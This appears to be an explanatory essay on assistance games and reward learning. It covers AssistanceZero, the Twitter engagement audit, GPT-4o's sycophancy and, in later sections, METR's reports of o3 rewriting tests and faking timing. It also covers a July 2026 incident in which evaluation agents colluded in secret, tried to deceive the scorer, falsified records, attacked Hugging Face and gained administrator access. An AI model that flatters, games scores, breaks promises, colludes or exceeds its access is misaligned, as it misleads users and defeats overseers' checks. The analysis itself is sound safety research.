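In an assistance game, an assistant helps a person reach a goal that only the person knows. Until recently, researchers had tried these games on problems with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a building task based on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person has to build a particular house block by block, and the assistant can see the person's actions but not the plan of the house. Each correct action by either of them earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong action loses them 1 point.

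A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. During training, a search program like the one AlphaZero uses in chess compares possible plans using both predictions.

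The assistant also needed simulated people to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several kinds with real builders, who had completed 25% of the house after three minutes. By then, a simulated person trained only to maximise reward had completed 79%, and one trained only to imitate recordings had completed 9%. One that combined imitation with planning had completed 26% and also predicted people's individual actions well. Shah and colleagues had recommended this kind of middle ground. The assistants that had practised with pure reward maximisers performed worst.

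Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others, based on how developers train language models. One predicted what the person would do next and acted when it was confident. The other was also trained to imitate an expert human helper. Each assistant worked with the same simulated person on 1,000 houses.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions the simulated person needed |
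|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the person | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

In a study with 16 people, each participant built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built several blocks in the wrong place and the person removed one or two, it would remove the rest.

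This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful helper in a fairly complex task. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat current methods, because the comparison was uneven. AssistanceZero trained in simulation with rewards based on the true plan, while the imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper. The comparison also left out an assistant with a reward model trained on human comparisons because, Laidlaw and colleagues explain, it would be hard to say whether a single step left was better than a single step up.

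They also suggest how to extend the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would score it against the real task. But the judge would be a reward module, and an assistant trained against it for long enough might learn to exploit its mistakes.

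### Simulated people, paid raters and short tasks

Simulated people are useful because the experimenter knows exactly what they want. Gao and colleagues could draw their curves only because they could look up the gold score of any answer. But a simulated person has a fixed, complete utility function because a programmer supplied one, so these experiments can't test whether real people have such a function, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. They also can't test what happens when someone's preferences change for reasons the programmer didn't include.

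Paid raters make real human mistakes, but they usually judge by someone else's standard. Most of the contractors in the 2017 experiments worked from a one- or two-sentence description and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. The reward models learned the contractors' understanding of what the researchers wanted. Wen and colleagues could count their evaluators' errors because every question had a known answer, but questions about what someone values often have no known answer.

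The people in the Minecraft study didn't choose their houses either. The experimenters assigned each person one at random, and the assistant had to work out that assigned goal. Participants rated the assistant as soon as they had finished, which was too early for them to regret a decision or discover that the assistant had changed their taste in houses. Longer interactions are also harder to study. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became too unstable to reveal much.

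A more direct test would have people pursue their own goals with a machine's help for several months, and ask them both during that time and at the end whether it had served them well. That would be slow and expensive, and the experimenters would have no known correct answers to check the final judgements against.

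## What deployed and frontier systems have shown

Hundreds of millions of people use systems that learn from what they click on or approve of, and developers run huge numbers of AI agents on tasks scored by a program. Nobody built these systems to test a theory about goals, and outsiders studying a failure depend on whatever records someone kept and chose to publish. But the failures involve real users and incentives rather than ones set up for an experiment.

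### Clicks as evidence of preference

Social media companies rarely ask users what they want to see, so they infer it from what users do. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with each one in any of ten ways, such as replying to it or staying on it for at least two minutes. Twitter treated engagement as evidence of what the user, who was the principal, wanted. But an insult can hold a user's attention even if the user doesn't want to see it.

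*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference between what Twitter showed people and what they said they wanted. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

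| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| The reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| The reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| The reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one, all tweets | +0.06 |
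| Wanting to see tweets like this one, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of the most recent tweets. The differences in what people wanted were much smaller. Overall, participants slightly preferred the ranked feed, so engagement carries some information about preferences. But they preferred the unranked political tweets to the ranked ones, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

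This looks like a wrong model of the user. The ranking treats the user's systematic attraction to angry political tweets as a wish to see them, and more click data wouldn't correct that error.

Asking people directly has problems too. Milli and colleagues took about 20 tweets per participant and re-ranked them by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A platform with millions of tweets might get a better result, because the researchers had few to choose from and Twitter's ranking algorithm had already picked about half of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

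### Whether feeds change their users

A more serious accusation is that recommender systems change people to make them easier to please, as in Carroll and colleagues' example, where a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Evidence for this would have to show both that people's tastes changed lastingly and that the system favoured certain content because of that change.

The Twitter audit can't show either, because participants reported how they felt immediately after reading each tweet. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which measured political hostility between two weeks and three months after the experiment began and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms. Such an experiment could still miss changes to the whole platform. If angry posts attract more attention, people may write more of them, making everyone's feed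 angrier, including the control group's.

An algorithm that scores each tweet by its predicted engagement is not directly optimized to shape users' tastes so that they engage more next month. But companies also choose between ranking algorithms by testing which ones keep users coming back. That process could favour an algorithm that changes people, even if nobody at the company intended it. This mechanism is plausible, but neither study tested it.

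### A model that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. One update made several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

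Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 0.4 higher than flattery, while users' ratings score flattery 0.8 higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the correction earns 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 more than flattery. At 30%, it still earns 0.04 more, but at 40%, flattery earns 0.08 more. Starting from 20%, two changes that each add ten percentage points to the ratings' share could look harmless separately but together make flattery the higher-scoring answer.

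The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial measured approval with the same kind of ratings that the company had just added to training, so if people tend to approve of flattery, it would raise both the training reward and the trial results. The expert testers were better placed to notice a problem because they also judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave.

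The GPT-4o sycophancy case favours the familiar explanation that the reward module measured approval, so training produced more of whatever people approved of. This doesn't require the model to have had approval as a goal, or to have represented it at all. In its first statement, quoted in a thread on its forum (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025)), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

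Still, this is the company's own early assessment. It doesn't compare versions with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The quick withdrawal is also evidence about correcting a model in a case where users could see the fault, OpenAI had kept the old version, and the model had no means of obstructing the change.

### Cheating on automatic scores

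METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them programming and research tasks that a program scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 and other models raised their scores by altering tests or scoring code, or by finding a stored answer used for scoring. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program. It submitted one that looked up the result the scorer had already calculated and interfered with the timing, so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

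Wang and colleagues classify flattery as exploiting surface features and rewriting tests as exploiting the environment, and they expect models to move from the first towards the second as they become more capable. The GPT-4o and o3 cases suggest that the kind of reward module also matters, since a chatbot that users rate has no test to rewrite.

METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring program and may also be harder. These figures could be too low, because METR's two detection methods may each miss cases. When METR tried both on the same runs by another model, looking for unusually high scores found three cases and having a model read the transcripts found four, but the two methods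 had only two cases in common.

Little of this cheating can be explained by the model misunderstanding what the user wanted. After o3 proposed one of its cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. In another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences. On some tasks, though, o3 consistently said that its exploit was what the user wanted.

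METR also had people attempt its tasks, paying them more for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because people could also cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally did.

The models receive no reward for their scores in METR's evaluations, so the cheating must come from something they learned earlier. It could be a habit that training rewarded, or it could depend on beliefs about what a grader wants. Højmark and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in versions of o3 from before safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the researchers had taught it that graders reward honesty or task completion. These beliefs made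 little difference to an early version.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and believed that a grader would examine their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and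 received full marks.

They instead spent days trying to learn how the scoring worked and how to deceive it. Some tried to substitute an easier test program, and others looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there.

METR's investigators, working with Redwood Research, used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack,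 although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions and traces the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the hidden library, copied the answer and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that led to the main model in the incident, as did probing of the surrounding computer systems when the expected tools were missing.

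OpenAI says that on July 19 agents also gained administrator access to some of its own research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used key material that earlier agents had left behind. METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13, so it offers no independent evidence about why they did this.

### Interference with reward or persistence at a task

Much of this resembles what theorists predicted. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, falsifying a record before a grader reads it is input tampering. Other agents looked for a way to alter the grading process itself, which would be function tampering. Cohen and colleagues expected capable agents to run experiments to learn where their reward comes from. In July, some agents set up alarms to send information about the scorer to the other agents once their own work was submitted.

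The unused flags show that these agents kept going because their goal was to get a grader to accept the flag. An agent whose only goal was to obtain the flag would have finished within hours, and one whose goal was to follow its instructions would have reported that the task was impossible.

OpenAI stresses persistence, which it had deliberately trained into the main model. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. These findings show that agents mostly turned to the scorer when honest work had failed, but an agent that cared only about its score would do the same, since honest work is often the easiest way to pass.

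The agents' treatment of one another fits the theory less well. In the standard models, a reward maximiser pursues its own reward, yet some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of them thought a grader would disqualify them anyway, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". But agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and METR noticed none that worked only on their own tasks and left the general work to others. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes that this carried over to the message board.

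Theorists also predicted that a reward maximiser would try to secure its reward permanently. METR (2026) reported in June that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July agents gained extensive access, but the reasoning METR describes is mostly about passing the evaluation and helping other agents pass.

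The best explanation seems to be that training had taught the agents to pursue a passing verdict, and to keep trying when ordinary methods failed. Passing verdicts and rewards occurred together during training, as the coin and the end of the level did in the coin game. The incident is therefore strong evidence that training on automatic scores can produce agents that interfere with scoring, but weaker evidence that such agents value reward itself. Turner's proposed test requires a choice between reward and finishing the task, and an agent with an impossible task never had that choice.

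The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the main cause is persistence, developers could remove impossible tasks and reward agents for admitting failure. If agents mainly follow their beliefs about the grader, they may behave well only where they expect someone to check. OpenAI found that its normal product set-up, including instructions to stay within bounds, could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym tasks. Both explanations predict an improvement, because an agent can also infer from such instructions what a grader is likely to penalise.

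### Disclosure and missing comparisons

The published explanation of the July incident changed considerably within six weeks. OpenAI's first account, on July 21, described agents stealing test solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. The August reports traced the events back to May and described agents trying to hide a cheat they had already found. Outside investigators helped correct the explanation because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

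OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says its report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, but both relied heavily on AI to search the transcripts.

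Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board or taken part in the attack. The investigators had no matching set from agents that received an impossible task and gave up, so they couldn't compare the two groups to find out why they behaved differently. The Twitter audit is stronger in this respect because it compared two feeds for every participant.

The missing agents also make it hard to say how common the behaviour was. OpenAI withheld the exact number it launched. If there were 20,000, about 6% joined the message board, and if there were 80,000, 1.5% did. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part in it. Even the lower figures come from an unusual setting, with hard hacking tasks and reduced safeguards. Companies also don't publish incident reports about runs in which an agent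 completes its task without misbehaving.
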